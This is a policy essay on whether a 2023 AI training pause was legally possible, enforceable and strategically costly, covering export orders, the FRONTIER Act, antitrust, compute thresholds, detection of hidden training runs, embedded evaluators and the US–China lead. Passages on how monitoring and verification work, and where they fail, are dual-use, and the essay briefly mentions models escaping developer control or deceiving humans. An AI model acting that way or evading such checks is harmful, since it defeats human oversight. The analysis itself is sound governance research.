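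Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that giving access might amount to giving away the technology, because a foreign lab could train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. But the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of extraction should count for a chatbot when it does not count for compiled software.

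Brookings had predicted that a moratorium would immediately face a court challenge. This much narrower order faced one after 11 days, when a customer with employees in Canada sued. A week later Commerce dropped the license requirement, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, so the courts did not have time to test the order fully. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, without such a letter, at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

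The episode shows how quickly an administration can improvise a power to control a model's release. Export law is harder to use against training, because it governs transfers and a company can train a model without transferring it to anyone. The letter came closest to restricting training when it shut out foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. It would also slow training at any lab that depends on foreign staff, but would not forbid training.

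### Bills that would allow a halt

In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Six weeks later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that went further than his proposal by covering training as well as deployment.

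Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The process would run as follows:

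1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. A final order, with written findings, lasts 90 days. Only then can a court review the case.
4. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

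The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order, and criminal liability for willful violations.

Even this would not have produced the pause FLI wanted. One provisional and one final order add up to 135 days, so a six-month pause would take at least one renewal. More importantly, each order has to name a developer and a model and describe the danger. FLI wanted all the labs to stop because nobody knew what the next generation of models would be able to do. In March 2023 the Secretary would have had to find that particular models threatened an imminent catastrophe, when most of those models did not exist yet.

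The bill has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, while the new one would override only weaker state laws.

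*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes much closer to what FLI asked for. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals who break the ban could get 20 years in prison. The pause requires no finding about any particular model and has no fixed length, so delays in writing the rules would prolong it. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in September's Republican-controlled Congress, and Forkast found no cosponsors.

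A draft of an earlier Sanders bill, which proposed a moratorium on AI data centers in March 2026, quotes the pause letter's central demand in full among the reasons for acting (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The letter therefore reached legislation, but only as a quotation three years later in a bill that has not passed.

Amodei's position has also changed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his November essay, says he now wants authorities to be able to stop training and internal use as well as release. They could do so if a model posed an unacceptable risk, or if a company's safeguards were too weak for a model that strong. He also wants a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a much stronger model may help improve its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next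 frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

No bill yet contains these principles. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He told followers online that the one federal draft the company had supported, in October, did not attempt what Amodei's essay describes. Common Dreams (2026), which reports his criticism, adds that the draft would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, objected to judging models case by case at all, arguing that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. If they are right, the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because by the time an official can prove that a danger is imminent, it may be too late to act.

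### Free speech and precedent

Courts could strike down even a statute that clearly authorized a halt. Brookings argued that the First Amendment protects the receipt of information, so a company that had gathered its data lawfully had "a good (though untested) argument" for a right to train on it. Case law offers some support for this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

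But since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), American courts have upheld rules aimed at conduct even when they also restrict protected speech, provided the rules serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A cap on training FLOP would be fairly easy to defend because it applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry papers. An order against a model because of what it might tell its users would be harder to defend. No American government has yet ordered a lab to stop training, so the argument remains untested, as it was in 2023.

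Andrew Ng feared the precedent a pause would set for other emerging technologies that governments do not understand. American agencies had halted technologies before. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and from 2014 to 2017 the government withheld funding from some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Neither led to routine freezes on new technologies. Ng could fairly answer that officials in those cases were responding to accidents, while FLI wanted them to act before any occurred.

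The Fable order comes closest to testing his worry. Officials acted within three days of the release, based on facts that Anthropic disputed. They reportedly had no plans to treat rival models with similar hacking abilities the same way. Mayer Brown warned that the reasoning could extend to any company selling AI over the internet. Commerce is not known to have issued another such order since.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had defended it as a last resort. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that in August he attacked the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and said it would delay models and handicap the country against China. The government could evidently halt a release without one. But it lacked a standard for deciding when to do so, and the safeguards against political favoritism that Amodei had requested days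 before the letter arrived. Whether a legislated pause in 2023 would have encouraged others is *untested*.

Brookings' claim about legal authority is *borne out* for training, the part FLI's moratorium depended on. No American body had clear power to stop a training run in 2023, and none does now. For release, the claim is only *partly borne out*, because Commerce took two models offline using a legal theory that may or may not have survived in court. Neither verdict means that a moratorium was legally impossible, because Brookings accepted that Congress has broad power over commerce. Congress has not used that power here in the 45 months since the letter.

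### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

Unlike a private agreement, a government order would let companies halt training without fear of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing to produce less is a textbook violation, and labs that jointly stopped training would be agreeing to delay their next products. Executives can go to prison for the worst offenses, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

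The solo halts of 2026 raise no problem under Section 1, because a lab that stops alone has made no agreement with anyone. Two labs that stop in the same week after their executives have talked are in a weaker legal position, because a court may infer an agreement from parallel behavior together with other evidence, such as those talks.

Good intentions do not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. European law is more explicit, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU names agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen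 and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A safety pause has a much better motive, and judges might well accept a narrow agreement on shared safety standards, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test whether a joint halt to training is legal.

Informal approval from the White House does not remove the antitrust risk. Oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up prices, and the Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity. The Accord of 2026 would therefore not by itself protect a joint pause. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets companies make government-supervised agreements that give them a defense against antitrust claims. Rivals may lawfully lobby together for a law that stops them all, so the labs'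 employees ran little antitrust risk by petitioning Washington in July. Brookings noted the irony that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair methods of competition, would have been telling competitors to stop and restart together.

### Where the line would fall

Brookings asked what size of system a moratorium would cover, who would measure it, and whether smaller systems might become just as powerful. Legislators have mostly answered with a compute threshold, which FLI had also suggested, though without a number. A compute threshold is attractive because developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

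A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). OpenAI has never published the figures for GPT-4. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that the model used about 280 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵.

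| Model or legal line | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU AI Act: model presumed to carry systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023 | about 5 × 10²⁵, a rougher estimate |
| Biden's order, SB 1047, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ |

GPT-4's training compute is thus about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. A moratorium that used the American threshold in 2023 would have allowed labs to use nearly five times GPT-4's compute, and Google to finish Gemini, the one training run that FLI's pause is known to have threatened. To match the letter, a regulator would have needed a threshold of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and an official figure for GPT-4's compute, which only OpenAI could supply.

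### Why the line goes out of date

A fixed threshold weakens as researchers learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared 21 months after GPT-4, beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests with about a sixth of the compute, as the eight-month rate predicts. If that rate held until December 2026, a lab could then match GPT-4 with a fiftieth of the original compute, far below any threshold in the table.

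Labs can also use compute after the main training run. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 count compute used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but not the compute a finished model uses when it works longer on a problem or when thousands of copies work together. This extra compute can let a model below the threshold do better than a larger one that answers immediately. Distillation is another gap, because the student model benefits from a stronger model's training without that compute counting towards its own total. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap, because an order against one model would also cover later models trained substantially on its outputs. But that helps only after the Secretary has identified a dangerous model.

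Legislators knew that their thresholds would become outdated, and they planned for it in different ways. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Senate bill S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to Congress Docket. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to move only upwards. That spares small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it leaves regulators no way to lower the threshold to cover much smaller models if they become dangerous.

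The alternative is to define the forbidden models by what they can do, as Sanders and Casar have tried. Their summary of early September covered AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. When they released the bill on 23 September, the wording was AI that "exceeds" them across most domains, according to a copy of their announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The two definitions could differ by a whole generation of models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, which some existing models arguably have already. A developer also cannot be certain before training whether a model will cross such a line.

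Events *partly bore out* the claim that nobody could draw a workable line. EU lawmakers and several American states have written definitions that companies can apply, which is more than Brookings expected. But Brookings was right to worry about smaller systems, and a threshold from 2023 would be a poor guide to which systems are dangerous today.

But FLI asked for only six months. At the eight-month doubling rate, better algorithms would have made the same compute about 1.7 times as effective by the end of the pause. GPT-4 had used nearly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, so a 1.7-fold gain is small next to the jump FLI feared. Labs could also have improved GPT-4 itself with cheap additional training, some of which FLI wanted them to do. A line at GPT-4's level would probably have blocked the next big jump for six months, as long as someone could tell whether a lab had crossed it.

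## Whether a forbidden training run could be detected

A limit on training compute restrains a lab only if someone would notice a violation. In a commentary, Brookings argued that violations of a moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to get and have few other uses, whereas AI models are made from data and computing power, which Brookings considered easy to get and useful for almost anything. Brookings expected that the government would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, with no easy way even to list which ones to ask.

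The Future of Life Institute had already argued that very few actors could train a model beyond GPT-4, and it wanted governments to track large pools of computing power. Each side was partly right, because anyone can rent a few chips by the hour, but hardly anyone can get tens of thousands for months. Whether a forbidden run could be detected therefore depends on how big it would have to be.

### How many chips GPT-4 needed

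Three numbers give a rough answer. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 chip, which according to *GPT-4 Predictions* can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format that suits training. Chips in a large cluster never reach that speed, because they wait for data from each other and have to restart after failures. *GPT-4 Tokens*, which reposts the SemiAnalysis figures, says that GPT-4's chips did useful work at 32 to 36 per cent of their maximum. At 35 per cent, the sum is:

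- Useful speed of one chip: 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 1.09 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second
- Total work: 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.09 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.92 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.2 million chip-days
- Time on 25,000 chips: about 89 days

SemiAnalysis itself estimated that the run took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check because some of the inputs also come from SemiAnalysis. OpenAI has not confirmed any of the inputs.

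By the same calculation, cheating during a six-month pause would also have been hard. A lab that secretly ran the same 25,000 chips throughout would have used only about twice as much compute as GPT-4 took. To repeat the nearly 70-fold jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it would have needed a far larger cluster, and would have had to buy, house and power it without anyone asking what it was for.

### The traces such a run leaves

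Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 drew 19 megawatts, about as much as 15,000 American homes. The local utility would know about a customer of that size, but factories and ordinary data centers can use as much, so electricity use alone would not have revealed a forbidden training run.

Purchase records would have been more useful. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, although the training run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. An investigator could have started with Nvidia's order book and Google's records of the chips it designs for itself. A lab that rented its chips would have paid much less, perhaps $63 million at SemiAnalysis's assumed price of a dollar per chip-hour, but the cloud company would have had the records.

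So the list that Brookings considered so difficult to draw up would have been short. No earlier model in Epoch AI's table of training power had used more than about an eighth of GPT-4's compute. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (July 2023), Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI's work was replicable. They named eight companies they expected to match it soon, three of them Chinese, and no universities.

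Staff could also expose a forbidden run. By Cottier and colleagues' count, OpenAI's technical report credits 284 contributors to GPT-4, up from 25 for GPT-3. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁴, or about 94 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it drops to about 25 per cent. For a given willingness to report, these figures are probably too high, because many contributors worked on GPT-4 part-time and may have known little about the main run, and colleagues tend to keep quiet together. Still, with a few hundred people involved, whistleblowing seems the most likely way for a secret run to come out, although Brookings treated it as an exception to its rule.

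### Finding the cluster is not finding the violation

Researchers with no official powers have become good at locating large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists over 500 of them worldwide, all from public data, and the biggest use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI has estimated, partly from satellite images, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a larger successor to GPT-4, at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

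Those ranges are too wide for enforcement. Multiplying the low ends gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high ends gives 16.5 million. Combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but an inspector with only these estimates could not tell a run just over a legal limit from one at half the limit. Epoch AI also had the advantage of knowing that GPT-4.5 existed. Its estimates for other large models often start from information that a developer breaking the rules would hide. It based its estimate for a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco on the parameter count and dataset size, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the finished model's test scores.

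FLI's exemptions would have made a forbidden training run harder to detect from outside, because labs could have gone on training smaller models and serving customers on the same chips. From the road or from orbit, a building that draws 19 megawatts looks the same whether it is training GPT-5 or answering questions on ChatGPT. This is the stronger half of Brookings' comparison with uranium, since a data center has dozens of possible uses and a centrifuge hall has very few. Telling permitted work from forbidden work requires access to the computers' logs or to the people who run the computers.

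### Why the job gets harder every year

Newer chips reduce the number of machines needed to reach a given amount of training compute. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 8,192 H100s could have repeated GPT-4's main training in 55 days. That is some 450,000 chip-days, a fifth of the original total. The H100 was already on sale when FLI published its letter.

Better algorithms let a lab stay under a FLOP limit and still build a model as capable as one that would once have reached it. A lab could by now match GPT-4 with perhaps a fiftieth of its compute.

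| Ways to match the original GPT-4 in 90 days | Compute in FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 methods, A100 chips | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 25,000 |
| 2023 methods, H100 chips | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 5,000 |
| December 2026 methods, H100 chips | about 4 × 10²³ | about 100 |

The last row is a loose extrapolation from the eight-month halving time. The plausible range of halving times, 5 to 14 months, gives 10 to 540 chips. Even 540 would fit in one room of an ordinary data center and cost under $20 million.

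Meanwhile, data centers have grown. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. One forbidden run over that period would use less than 2 per cent of the site's capacity. A run that needed one of the world's largest clusters to itself in 2023 could now pass for routine activity in a cluster owned by someone else.

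The size of a training run has also become a poorer guide to how capable the resulting model is. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it had put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute brought better returns. Inspectors who watched only for the largest run would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5, the older model.

The very largest runs are still hard to hide. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 17 times GPT-4's compute and drew 110 megawatts. Regulators could still enforce a rule covering only the largest current runs by tracking power supply and hardware orders, but to enforce a limit fixed at GPT-4's level for years, they would have to find ever smaller clusters. Brookings' objection is therefore much stronger against the long bans that some campaigners now want than against a six-month pause.

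### A design for a long ban

The most detailed plan for policing forbidden training runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/21 of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

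To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to count because so few factories can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inside those buildings, inspectors with permanent physical access would check whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would do some of the checking, so fewer inspectors would be needed.

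The allowance is only 16 chips because of the limits on training compute. At the speed SemiAnalysis assumed for H100s, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and more than three and a half years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone cheating would have to link many small clusters over ordinary network connections, which is slow, though engineers are getting better at it. The plan also restricts research on more efficient algorithms, since each improvement would make the allowance more dangerous. That would be far more intrusive than anything FLI proposed, and a government that doesn't share MIRI's view of the danger is unlikely to accept it.

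Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They admit that the political will does not exist, and the on-chip devices still have to be developed. But the inspectors' basic task, finding out whether 10,000 chips are training something, needs no scientific breakthrough. It is much simpler than predicting what a model will do in the real world, which tests of the model's behavior often fail to do, according to evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

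### What chip smuggling shows

American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a field trial of hardware tracking, and the results are poor. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer that allegedly helped provide restricted chips to China. According to the *New York Times*, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, until 23 November 2026.

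Officials in this case had suspicions long before they acted, so a lack of clues does not explain the delay. But the public hears mostly about the smugglers who attract suspicion, and nobody has a firm count of the chips that got through. The government has much better records of lawful sales. Files released in November show that by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers and none of them had shipped.

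Some Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centers abroad instead of smuggling them. The Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule on this loophole until 16 November. A registry of chip locations would not have detected these rentals, since the chips were where they were supposed to be. Nvidia now says it will make some overseas cloud providers verify the location of their chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, want Congress to add it to the annual defense bill. Neither measure would show what a chip is computing or for whom.

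Chip smuggling is an imperfect comparison for a pause in 2023, and the differences mostly favor FLI. Smugglers move chips across borders, through shell companies, to buyers beyond the reach of American courts, while FLI's pause had to cover a few well-known companies whose clusters were in buildings anyone could find. The smuggling record is better evidence of whether the world could police MIRI's treaty, under which a few thousand missing chips could matter a great deal.

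### Inspectors inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders see some of their internal work. In September 2026 Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company, and called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

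He took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, and a bank cannot choose them or make them leave. The AI companies, by contrast, choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see. Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, but so far they depend on the companies' consent.

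Anthropic has gone furthest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six people from METR had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Its other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs permission to publish. Accenture, another evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

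OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, the groups can see source code, training data and saved versions of models still in training, and that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, and one, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved in advance. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms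 it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

These restrictions matter more for catching a forbidden run than they might for testing a model. An inspector reading source code sees only what the company has decided to show, whereas gossip about a secret project would turn up on Slack or over lunch.

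METR's work at Anthropic suggests that inside access can reveal things that outsiders miss. In its report on AI's role in Anthropic's research, METR estimated that capabilities were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would have supported a less alarming conclusion, and that the acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased ones. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

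Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot watch everything at a frontier lab. They could probably still spot a run that ties up thousands of chips for months, because so much of the company would be working on it. But they can't see inside a rival company that hasn't invited anyone in. Google, Meta and xAI have promised outside audits under the White House Accord but are not known to have admitted evaluators on METR's terms.

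| Method | State in December 2026 | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power estimates | In use by independent researchers | Where a large cluster is and roughly how big |
| Location checks on chips | Announced by Nvidia for some cloud providers abroad; a legal mandate is before Congress | Whether a chip has left its declared site |
| Embedded evaluators | At work at Anthropic; starting on narrower terms at OpenAI | What a consenting lab is training |
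| Worldwide chip registry | Designed only | Who has enough chips for a large run |
| Resident data-center inspectors | Designed only | Whether chips are training models or running them |
| Tamper-resistant devices on chips | Still to be developed | The same, with fewer visits |

No government imposed a moratorium, so the claim that violations would go undetected is untested. For 2023, the estimate firmly contradicts Brookings. To secretly train a model well beyond GPT-4, an American lab would have needed tens of thousands of the best chips then in use, or several thousand of the newest, and a few hundred people to keep quiet. It would probably have been found out, though perhaps not within the six months.

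Brookings' premise that computing power is easy to get is *not borne out* at the scale FLI had in mind. Its other premise, that the same chips have endless lawful uses, is *borne out*, and matters more now that a run the size of GPT-4's needs only a small part of one data center. If such runs were banned today, "nearly impossible to detect" would still be too strong for a lab with evaluators inside it, but close to right for a lab without them.

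## How much of the American lead over China a six-month pause would have cost

American authorities could not have enforced a pause on Chinese labs. Brookings thought it obvious that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, so foreign companies would keep building large systems and the United States would end up at a disadvantage. Daniel Petre, a veteran technology investor, asked whether people really thought the Chinese would stop too if the big American companies "magically" did. Meyer, who reported his remark, also cites the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank usually friendly to big technology companies, which wanted the United States to speed up so that China would not race ahead. Eric Schmidt said a pause would "simply benefit China".

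The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked labs everywhere to stop, and these critics assumed that the Chinese ones would refuse. FLI replied that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody wins by being first to build a system that nobody can control. But Schmidt's objection didn't depend on China catching up. A lead can shrink without disappearing, so he and FLI could both be right. If Chinese labs had refused to pause, what matters is how many months of its lead the United States would have lost.

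### A model of the lead

Let *L* be the leader's advantage in months and *P* the length of the pause in months. Let *k* be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader moving. Then:

Lead after the pause = *L* − *P*(1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0, the follower continues at full speed and the lead shrinks by the full length of the pause. If *k* is 1, the follower stops when the leader does and the lead stays the same. With a lead of 14 months, a six-month pause and a *k* of 0.5, the follower gains 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 months, and the leader restarts 11 months ahead.

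| Lead before a six-month pause | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 8 | 11 | 12.8 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 3 months | −3 | 0 | 1.8 |

A negative number means that the follower ends up ahead. If the lead is more than six months, the leader stays ahead whatever *k* is, as long as the pause doesn't make the follower work faster than usual. If the lead is less than six months, who ends up ahead depends on *k*.

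The formula also assumes the leader makes no progress during a pause, but FLI's pause would have allowed smaller training runs and most research. *P* should therefore be the progress the leader loses, which can be much less than the length of the pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) gives an extreme example. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model also describes a period when AI does much of the research, so its ratio of lost progress to pause length can't be applied to 2023.

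### How a follower depends on the leader

Distillation is the most direct form of dependence, because a lab that trains on a stronger model's answers gets part of the benefit of training that somebody else paid for. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese labs. By September 2026 the American government was accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" theft through distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

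How much distillation helps is in dispute. The main example is Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It came close to the best American models on popular tests but trailed far behind in hacking and mathematics, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that this unevenness could be a sign of distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi was sure that Moonshot had distilled from Anthropic's Claude, probably from Claude Fable 5, and equally sure that this was nowhere near the whole explanation. The timing casts slight doubt on Fable 5 as the source, because Anthropic had released it 37 days before Kimi K3 and the Commerce Department's letter kept it offline for about half of that time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubted that distillation alone could explain the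 model's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

Open-weight releases and published methods raise *k* too, because a follower can build on them without repeating the work. Even if a rival keeps its method secret, other labs learn that the idea works and is worth spending money on once the product is on sale.

A follower with its own researchers, data and chips has a lower *k*. The Chinese government has been funding a domestic version of every part of the AI supply chain, and a halt to training in California would not slow a chip factory in Shanghai.

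A long lag also lowers *k*, because a lab that has not yet caught up with the leader's existing models can keep copying them throughout a pause. FLI exempted products already on the market, so GPT-4 would have stayed on sale in 2023. Meta could still have given away Llama 2 in July, because it was weaker than GPT-4. Chinese labs would have had more than enough to study for six months. A lab just behind the frontier, however, soon runs out of stronger models to learn from. So *k* tends to be lower when the lead is larger, which makes the top right and bottom left corners of the table the least realistic.

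### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. For every day since 2023, Epoch AI took the day's best Chinese model and counted back to the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

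The maximum gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed on the index until May 2024. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie, in the same month as GPT-4, and Prakash reported that the disappointing launch took $3 billion off the company's market value. In October 2023 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that a new version, Ernie 4.0, was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Even if he was right, that was seven months after GPT-4's release, and FLI's pause would already have ended.

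The figure of 14 months is approximate, and "about a year" is safer. Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-4's score runs from about 119 to 130 points. It found that models of that type were improving by about 6 points a year, so the margin covers nearly two years of progress. Counting from release also understates OpenAI's lead, because the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it.

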